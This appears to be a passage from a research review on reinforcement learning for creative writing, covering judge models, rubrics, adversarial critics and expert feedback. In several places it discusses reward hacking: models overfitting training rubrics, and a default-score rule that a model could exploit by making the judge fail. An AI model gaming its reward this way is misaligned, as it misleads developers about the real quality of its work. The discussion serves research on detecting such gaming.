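A judge that compares stories with each other doesn't need a consistent scale of marks. The average reward stays at one half, so it can't drift upwards as the judge becomes more generous, but developers also can't use a rising score as a warning sign of reward hacking. The reward also doesn't reflect how much better one story is than another, so a tiny difference can count as much as a large one.

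The researchers also give a mathematical argument for judging criteria separately. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in a single verdict, it provides roughly 1/169 as much information about each criterion as a separate verdict would, because the information falls with the square of the weight. Separate verdicts require 13 times as many comparisons, so the net advantage is about thirteenfold.

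The calculation assumes that the judge detects a difference on one criterion as reliably as an equal difference in overall quality. This may not be true of fiction, since a reader can often tell which story is better before knowing why. Judging each criterion separately also requires 364 comparisons per prompt for eight stories and all 13 criteria, whereas eight mathematics answers need only eight quick checks against an answer key.

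### What happens with a fixed rubric

For comparison, Motwani and colleagues trained the same model with a fixed rubric and a judge that scored each story individually. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum. But when GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's stories with those of the untrained model, the trained model's win rate levelled off early, at about 55 to 65%. With the curriculum, the win rate kept rising, reaching about 75% by step 1,300. These figures are averages over five training runs, and GPT-5.2 had no part in the training.

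The model trained on a fixed rubric also repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained nonsense. In one, stray symbols interrupt the opening sentence, which describes a reporter's work. An attentive reader would notice this, but the training had not penalised such errors enough to prevent them.

The researchers trained several models for 200 steps, each on one criterion such as plot or character. Each model's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. This suggests that training on a criterion can help at first and then do harm, even if the judge continues to apply it correctly. The researchers therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps.

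On the public version of their research, Motwani and colleagues compare the curriculum to a teacher who adds one lesson at a time, and argue that the moving target makes cheating harder. But their own tests suggest that pairwise comparison contributed more to the quality of the stories:

| Training method | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% |
| Curriculum, separate scores | 55.7% |
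| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

Without the curriculum, switching to pairwise comparisons added 12.1 points. The curriculum then added another 4.3 points, but it made no improvement when the judge scored stories separately. Each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, and GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. The order of the lessons also seems unimportant, since three random orders did at least as well on this test as the one the researchers designed.

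The same method gave a different pattern on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health. The curriculum with separate scores improved results by 13.40%, almost as much as the full method's 14.60%. The researchers attribute this to health criteria being easier to verify, which lets a judge give meaningful scores without comparing answers. For fiction, removing the comparisons lowered the win rate by 18 points. This supports the idea that tasks without checkable criteria need a different kind of reward, but it doesn't suggest that models can't be trained on them.

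The training was shorter than its 1,300 steps suggest, because each step appears to have used only eight stories for one prompt. That would total about 10,400 stories, which Song and colleagues, using 256 outputs per step, would have produced in about 41 steps. Progress past step 1,000 therefore doesn't show that training on fiction can continue as long as training on mathematics.

### What human readers preferred

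Motwani and colleagues also asked three professionals with experience of creative writing to compare stories by the trained and untrained models. Each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story, and the order was random. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and the researchers found no sign that the readers favoured longer stories.

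These readers had no part in the training, and the judge that supplied the rewards was only a copy of the original model. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can become a better writer without an answer key or a stronger critic. The gains were smaller on particular qualities, with readers preferring the trained model 66.5% of the time for creativity and 61.5% for coherence.

But the readers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the curriculum works better than a fixed rubric comes from other models. The readers also saw stories only from the end of training, so their judgments can't show whether the last few hundred steps helped. The evidence on that comes from GPT-5.2, which did little better than chance on literary texts in Chen and colleagues' test.

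Other model judges also preferred the trained model, though less consistently. On a separate writing benchmark, its stories won 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored each story separately against a rubric, the average fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

The starting model was also weak. Training raised its win rate against an untrained model twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%, so a developer could still have got better stories by using the larger model. Larger models also benefited from the method, with win rates against their untrained versions reaching 75.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

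One of the researchers' sample stories still moralizes after training, although the rubric rewarded showing instead of telling and avoiding "moralizing conclusions". A young envoy from Earth visits a colony where humans have split into several subspecies, and near the end announces that "the greatest act of diplomacy is not to impose your will". The untrained model's version closes with a similar lesson. The trained model's story has more vivid details, such as glowing ink and flowers that change colour, but it omits the envoy's cloak, which the prompt had requested. A single example can't show how common these faults are, but a judge copied from the untrained model may not penalize that model's habits enough.

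### How much a better judge helps

Training with a more accurate judge should produce better stories, and *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human readers. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, used these choices to train a generative reward model, which analyses qualities such as plot and character before making a judgement.

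The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasoning. They kept an example only if Gemini's choice matched the screenwriters' regardless of which continuation came first. Only about 1,400 examples passed, roughly a third, while random guessing would have passed a quarter. The researchers used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the screenwriters' choice, and added pairs on which several leading models made the same choice.

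On 500 new pairs, the finished reward model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini. A conventional reward model of the same size, which gives only a score, agreed 54.1% of the time. Fein and colleagues found the reverse on LitBench, where reasoning didn't help. But they had about 44,000 training pairs, and a model that gives only a score may need more data to learn what readers like.

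The researchers then used each reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories from an outline and descriptions of the characters. People preferred stories from the model trained with the more accurate reward model 62.7% of the time. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, these reward models have a *J* of about 0.37 and 0.08, so the model trained with the better one should learn more than four times as fast. The difference readers saw was smaller, but the theory predicts the speed of learning, not how often readers will notice the improvement.

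Li and colleagues credit the reward model's detailed feedback, but the writing model never receives it. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one story at random as a reference and gives each of the others a reward of +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. The feedback can therefore help the writing model only by making these preferences more accurate. Some comparisons are also wasted, because if the reference is the best or worst story in the group, a perfect reward model gives all the others the same reward, and the writing model learns nothing about how they differ.

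Annotators also compared the trained writer with other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first comparison is the best measure of what reinforcement learning added. The win over Gemini also reflects the writing model's earlier training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on excerpts from published novels. People made the comparisons, so the gains can't be an artefact of the reward model's scores. But the reward model learned the preferences of a particular group of screenwriters, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not represent other tastes or cultures.

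### Giving the writer the rubric

If much of the gain comes from learning what a judge wants, a developer could tell the model that directly. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) gave their model a rubric with each writing task. Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric by listing 15 to 20 possible criteria for the task, merging them into five to eight, and describing what earns each score. Qwen3-32B also wrote the training examples and supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

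The table shows how the stages changed a 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, where the highest possible score is 1:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitate examples, without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitate examples, with rubrics | 0.816 |
| Imitate examples, with rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning produced about a quarter of the total gain. Having the rubric during training and writing seems to have mattered more, but only if the rubric was good. When Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics in a single step, imitation training with them scored 0.719, slightly worse than imitation training without rubrics. Rubrics also helped models that received no further training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it could revise its work using rubric-based feedback.

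A separate model made for WritingBench gave these scores, so the judge was independent of the model that supplied the rewards. Four experts who didn't know which model had written each text also scored the trained models higher, with the average rising from 0.546 to 0.708 for the small model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a larger one. This is further evidence of real improvement, though WritingBench covers much more than fiction. The experts also scored both trained models above LongWriter-Zero-32B, a larger model that other researchers had trained for writing, which averaged 0.684. But they read texts only from the finished versions of Writer-R1, so we can't tell from their scores how much reinforcement learning contributed.

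When the judge failed to return a usable score, Zhao and colleagues assigned a default reward of 0.4. This is harmless if such failures are rare and random. But a model whose writing usually scored below 0.4 could raise its reward by causing these failures instead of writing better.

### How stories grow alike

A judge can make a model's stories more alike even if it makes no serious mistakes. Motwani and colleagues analyse a simplified form of training in which each step multiplies the probability of a story by e^(β*R*), where *R* is the story's reward and β sets the size of the step. Each step then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

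Suppose half of a model's versions of Margaret's story are comedies and half are sad, and that the judge prefers the sad version in 54% of comparisons. With rewards from pairwise comparisons, a sad version earns 0.04 more than a comedy on average, however common each kind is. If β is 1, the odds in favour of a sad version grow like this:

| Training steps | Sad versions for each comedy |
|---|---|
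| 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 55 |

Even a judge's slight preference for other kinds of stories can make comedies almost disappear from a model's writing during training. An answer key for mathematics doesn't favor one correct method over another, because it gives every correct solution the same reward. Training on mathematics can still narrow a model's range for other reasons.

A penalty for drifting from the original model would slow this process. But when Motwani and colleagues added one, it also prevented the improvement, and the trained model won only 50.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. They also tried rewarding stories that differed from the others in the group, as measured by the model's internal representations. This lowered the win rate from 73.9% to 60.0%, although scores on another benchmark rose slightly.

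To measure loss of variety, the researchers tracked the entropy of the model's next-token choices, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when the model nearly always picks the same one. For tokens with probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47 bits.

The model trained on a fixed rubric ended with 73% of its original entropy, compared with 93% for the model trained with pairwise comparisons and the curriculum. Without the curriculum, the pairwise model lost 17% of its entropy within 300 steps. The curriculum therefore seems to improve variety more than quality. It also reduced repetition: the repetition score, where lower is better, fell from 11.51 before training to 7.52 with the curriculum, but rose to 13.58 with the fixed rubric.

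Preserving variety also helps training continue, because a judge provides no training signal when a model's stories are all equally good. However, entropy measures variety in word choice, not in plots or ideas. A model could describe Margaret's walk to the library in a hundred different ways and still have the librarian forgive her in every story.

Models from different companies already show this kind of sameness. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the answers described time as a river, and most of the others described it as a weaver. The models had gone through many kinds of training, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. But it does suggest that a judge from another company may be less independent than it seems, because it may give high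 scores to the same familiar images that the writing model tends to produce.

Comparing stories in pairs is a poor way to detect sameness, even when people do it. A reader who sees one story from each model may prefer the trained model's every time without learning that all its stories end the same way. The reader would have to read many of that model's stories to notice.

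## Extending self-improvement to tasks without a correctness test

People who read hundreds of a model's stories could notice that they all end the same way, but they can't read that many after every training step. A developer who wants a model to keep improving at fiction needs a substitute for human readers most of the time. Researchers have tried splitting quality into parts that are easier to check, relying on critical skill that a model learned from mathematics, treating expert writing as the standard, and consulting an expert at intervals during training.

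### Breaking quality into parts

Medical advice rarely has one correct wording, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write such a list for each of about 40,000 questions, half medical and half scientific. The models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items per question, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

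During training, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each item. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ·*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric had one item of each kind and an answer missed only the important one, the reward would be 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

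Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten, worked better overall. Compared with training on marks from a judge without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more independent evidence because that test is multiple choice and has an answer key, whereas the model that supplied the training rewards also marked the final answers on HealthBench.

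A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers had kept out of training:

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
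| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric raised the score by 8.1 points even without outside information, so splitting a judgment into separate criteria can help by itself. Adding the reference answer raised the score by another 3.9 points. But the test also uses rubrics to grade answers, which probably favours models trained with them.

The rubrics have to suit the question. When Gunjal and colleagues used one general list for every question, with items such as whether the response was concise, the model did worse. For the library story, a specific rubric might include an item on whether the reader learns why the bird guide matters to Margaret. But that item would penalise a good version that leaves the reason a mystery, and there is no reference answer for deciding whether to include it.

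Adding up the marks for each item also lets strengths hide a serious fault. A story could follow the prompt, avoid clichés and still score well despite an ending that ruins it. On one story benchmark, Motwani and colleagues gave low marks more influence by averaging the square roots of the marks and squaring the result. Two equally weighted marks of 9 and 1 then give 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

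Developers can at least keep track of which rubric items depend on opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each item for checking by either a program or a judge model. The program checks items with a definite target, such as the text in an image. For a story, most items would still go to the judge model.

### Making the critic prove its point

Checking every item is expensive for a long text and impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, avoids this by having a critic choose what to check. If *R*(*c*) is 1 when an output meets criterion *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

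product of all *R*(*c*) = lowest *R*(*c*)

Both sides equal 1 only if the output meets every criterion. A critic that always found a fault when there was one would therefore make the full list of criteria unnecessary.

For a biography, the critic picks one claim as likely false, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new faults as the writer removes the old ones.

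The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Scores from a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Check the fact the critic chose | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The test included only 50 biographies, so the two-point lead over checking every fact could be due to chance. The reduction in checks is much clearer, and it was larger for code, where *RLAC* needed 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million and scored slightly higher on average, 56.6 compared with 55.9. The untrained model had scored 55.1, so neither method improved its programs much.

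The validator was essential. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's share of correct facts fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. The critic also had to keep learning. With a fixed critic, the share rose to 82.5%, but partly because the model stated fewer facts, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training.

*RLAC* suggests stories as a future use. The method suits continuity errors, such as the one about Dr Watson's wound, because a validator can check them. In the draft about Margaret, the book was due in March 1984 and she has felt guilty for forty years. If a revision set the scene in 2010, a critic could quote the conflicting lines, and a validator could confirm that fewer than forty years had passed.

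Readers also agree fairly well about such faults. For *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), two assessors read each of 36 stories and looked for 19 kinds of consistency error, quoting the text as evidence. Of the 684 decisions, both assessors reported an error in 7 and only one did in 11. Their kappa was about 0.55, far above the copy-editors' agreement on whether a text was slop.

But even if every reported error was real, there was only one for every two stories. A writer that rarely contradicts itself would learn little from a critic that looks for contradictions. The writer could also avoid contradictions by leaving out dates, names and other details, much as the biographer with the fixed critic wrote fewer facts. And no external validator could confirm that an ending is flat. If a judge model did this instead, the critic would learn to make whatever complaints the judge accepts.

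### Carrying critical skill over from checkable tasks

A critic might become a better judge of stories by practising on mathematics and code. Moonshot AI used this idea to train its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several responses to an open-ended request, then acts as its own critic and compares them in pairs, using rubrics that cover the company's general values, known forms of reward hacking and, for some requests, criteria that people wrote for them.

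Throughout this training, Moonshot AI also updates the critic using the model's attempts at tasks with checkable answers. The company reasons that a critic that stays accurate on those tasks will also make better subjective judgments. Updating the critic could help because a fixed critic may become too weak as the model improves.

Practice on mathematics can teach a critic to read closely, apply a standard consistently and notice contradictions, but it can't teach the critic whether readers would prefer Margaret's story as a comedy. According to the report, the method improved creative writing, but the benchmarks it lists cover areas such as coding, mathematics, factual accuracy and long documents, and none of them tests fiction. Its account of the method also doesn't compare the critic with one that had no practice on checkable tasks.

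Other parts of the training could also have improved the writing. The company started with a high temperature, so that the model would try more varied responses, and lowered it later. It cut off and penalised responses over a length limit, which discourages the padding that judges often reward.

Independent evidence for this kind of transfer is thin. Critique Fine-Tuning improved general conversation as well as mathematics, but the judge in the conversation test may have favoured the critic's style. In Chen and colleagues' test of literary judgment, a later model, Kimi-K2.6, did little better than chance, yet it rarely changed its verdict when they reversed the order of the texts. We would expect this result if consistency carries over from checkable tasks but taste doesn't. However, Moonshot AI may have changed its methods between the two models.

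DeepSeek tried to improve the critic by having it apply more standards. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a 27-billion-parameter reward model writes its own principles and critiques several times, then combines the results by vote. Repeated sampling improved its judgments more than switching to a larger model did, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters. Using a second model to help combine the samples worked better than a plain vote. But more sampling can't correct a preference that all the samples share, so a developer would still have to compare the model's judgments with readers' choices.

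### Using expert writing as the standard

Published work by good writers reflects many decisions about what to include and how to say it, and developers can use this work without paying for new annotations. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such work at Meta to test model judges. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges.

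The judges preferred the model's version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used rubrics based on instructions from GPT-5.6, they gave the model's version a higher score every time. The researchers conclude that training on such judgments would encourage worse writing. Their conclusion assumes that the published versions were better, which is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but the human comparisons they report don't test this.

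They then developed rubrics that favour the originals:

1. A model follows a set of general instructions to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's section and a model's section.
3. Another model looks at the cases where the expert scored too low and rewrites the instructions to widen the expert's lead.
4. After several repeats, the writing model trains on rubrics from the best instructions.
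5. The process starts again with the improved writer, and ends when new rubrics no longer put the expert ahead.

The original rubrics listed each paper's claims and results and rewarded sections that mentioned as many as possible, although a good introduction leaves most of them out. The new rubrics gave credit for choosing well and staying within the section's purpose. In a trial with 13 papers, the change raised the experts' average score from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7.

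Rubrics designed to separate human writing from model writing could reward human authorship instead of quality. A model rewrote the instructions, and the researchers told it to avoid "superficial tells". Under the rubrics, high-quality papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's writing, but weak papers scored only 0.37 points higher, so the rubrics seem to measure quality to some extent.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on the rubrics from the first two rounds and kept the third set for testing. GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, on a scale where the human authors get 10:

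| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round, the model scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but much worse on the second set and no better on the third. The researchers could detect this reward hacking only because they had made new rubrics. The second round corrected it. The finished model tied with Claude 5.5 Opus on the third set, which was never used in training.

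The second set also shows that experts can outscore one model on a rubric without outscoring others. The researchers made the set to catch the faults of the model after its first round, and it did. But the untrained model, GPT-5.6 and most of the other models they tested scored higher on it than the human authors.

The fiction task was to continue scenes from out-of-copyright books, some by Pulitzer and Nobel winners. One round of training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best other model. However, this test used the rubrics from training, and a similar gain on academic papers had disappeared on new rubrics. In another experiment, the rubrics kept changing during training, and the model scored 6.0 on the original fixed ones, a smaller gain but better evidence of improvement.

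The researchers also made 38 blind comparisons themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and on 19 of 20 story continuations. In the stories, this was partly because the untrained model used poor similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". The results are too lopsided to be luck, but the researchers had designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also didn't compare the trained model with stronger models or with the original authors.

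Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed when announcing the work in September that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Nobody outside Meta had tested the method by then. The comparisons support the more modest conclusion that training made a mid-sized model write noticeably better, as judged by its developers.

Training on the story rubrics also changed the prose in ways the judge did not penalise. The average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, while the human authors averaged 17.1. Li and colleagues then added a program that rewarded the model for matching the authors' sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation. The average fell to 19.7 words, and the rubric score did not drop.

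The method helped less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. The researchers partly blame the judge used in training. The model also had to write each section from the title and heading alone, and a better rubric can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

This approach doesn't measure whether writing is good in ways the expert's is not. A continuation could be funnier than the original and still lose marks for not matching its tone. The books are also old enough to be out of copyright, so the model learns from the tastes of earlier generations. Once the rubrics no longer separate the model's writing from the expert's, training on them can't improve the model further, even if both could be better.

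### Going back to the expert during training

Experts can also comment on the model's own work, which reveals faults that no published text contains. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) turns experts' margin comments on documents into rubrics. In a judge model's scoring, refining the rubrics made them cover more of the important criteria in five of six fields, but also include slightly more items that didn't belong. A rubric drawn from comments on early drafts will miss the faults that appear later in training.

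In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested the effect of ongoing feedback. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and another copy of the model graded them. At intervals, Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model standing in for a human expert, wrote critiques of the latest stories, which the researchers used to update the grader.

They first trained the writer directly on the expert's own scores. This took roughly 150,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100. They then measured how much of this gain each cheaper method could recover:

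share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

| How the grader learned from the expert | Share of the gain recovered | Expert judgments, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| New rubrics in its instructions | Up to 35% | About 1/50 |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80% | As few as 1/20 |
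| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | About 1/3 |

The written critiques helped the grader stay reliable as the stories changed. When it learned only to predict the expert's scores, the stories started getting worse within 200 steps of each update. When it learned only from critiques, it did as well as when it learned from both. The comparison isn't perfect, because the grader that learned only scores also stopped writing out its reasoning. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that critiques can be useful in training on fiction.

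Ye and Benton also worked out when a grader should help. For a small training step with learning rate η, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

change ≈ η · average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

The result is positive when the expert tends to give high scores to the stories that the grader rates above average. In practice, this agreement weakened as training continued, and the expert's scores sometimes fell while the result was still positive, so a developer can't rely on a single measurement of the grader taken before training.

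A developer also can't assume that this training produces better stories. The same expert model wrote the critiques and gave the final scores, so the experiment shows how efficiently a grader can learn one model's preferences. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs become nearly identical, and the researchers had to stop that training early.

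Needing fewer critiques would still save a lot of time if human experts wrote them. If reading a story and writing a careful critique took 15 minutes, 150,000 critiques would take 37,500 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Writing one twentieth as many would take about a year. But people would disagree with one another more than the model disagreed with itself, so the grader would have less consistent critiques to learn from.

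### When the standard is expensive and when there isn't one

Ye and Benton distinguish between work that is too difficult for anyone to judge and work that people can judge, but too slowly to keep up with training. Their method is for the second kind. A magazine editor could say which version of Margaret's story suits the magazine, but could not do so 150,000 times. A developer can instead use a faster grader and check it against the editor's judgments.

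Much of the expert's work goes into those checks. In Ye and Benton's experiment with rubrics on stories, the expert's critiques of 10 stories were enough to write a new rubric. Choosing the best of 20 candidate rubrics took 800 judgments, and each check on whether the writer was getting worse took another 100. They also found it hard to undo the damage once a writer had learned to exploit its grader. A developer with limited expert judgments should therefore reserve many of them for testing and save earlier versions of the model.

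Detailed advice at the start may also be a good use of an expert's time. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI agent designed tests of research skill that were meant to be hard but fair. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98.0 on a test that the agent designed alone. On a test about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83.1 when a person had stated the aim in one sentence and 65.9 when the person had given detailed instructions and sources. The benefit was smaller on a second topic, where the score fell from 90.7 to 84.4.

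People can often judge part of a piece of work quickly but have to wait to judge the rest. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a research plan uses real data, but may need months to find out whether the experiment was worth doing. If training rewards only passing the quick checks, it doesn't teach the model to propose experiments that turn out well. The developer could run a small random sample of the planned experiments and use the results to correct the grader, although the corrections would arrive late.

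Fast checks are still worth using where they exist, even when other judgments are slow. When Li and colleagues selected coding problems for training, they tried replacing the step that ran the code with a judge model that compared answers with the known solution. With the judge, the trained model's average score was 25.0 instead of 34.0, not far above the 21.0 it had before training.

None of this helps if readers' tastes differ, because there is then no shared standard to find. A developer can test for this by showing the same people the same pairs again some weeks later. If each person mostly repeats their earlier choices and people still disagree with each other, more votes won't settle the question.

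When tastes differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences to use or let each user say what they want. A user who asks for a comedy about a woman who can't get anyone to punish her has ruled out the version with the dead father. A judge can then compare comedies with each other. It may still be wrong about which is funniest, but the user can read the result and correct it.
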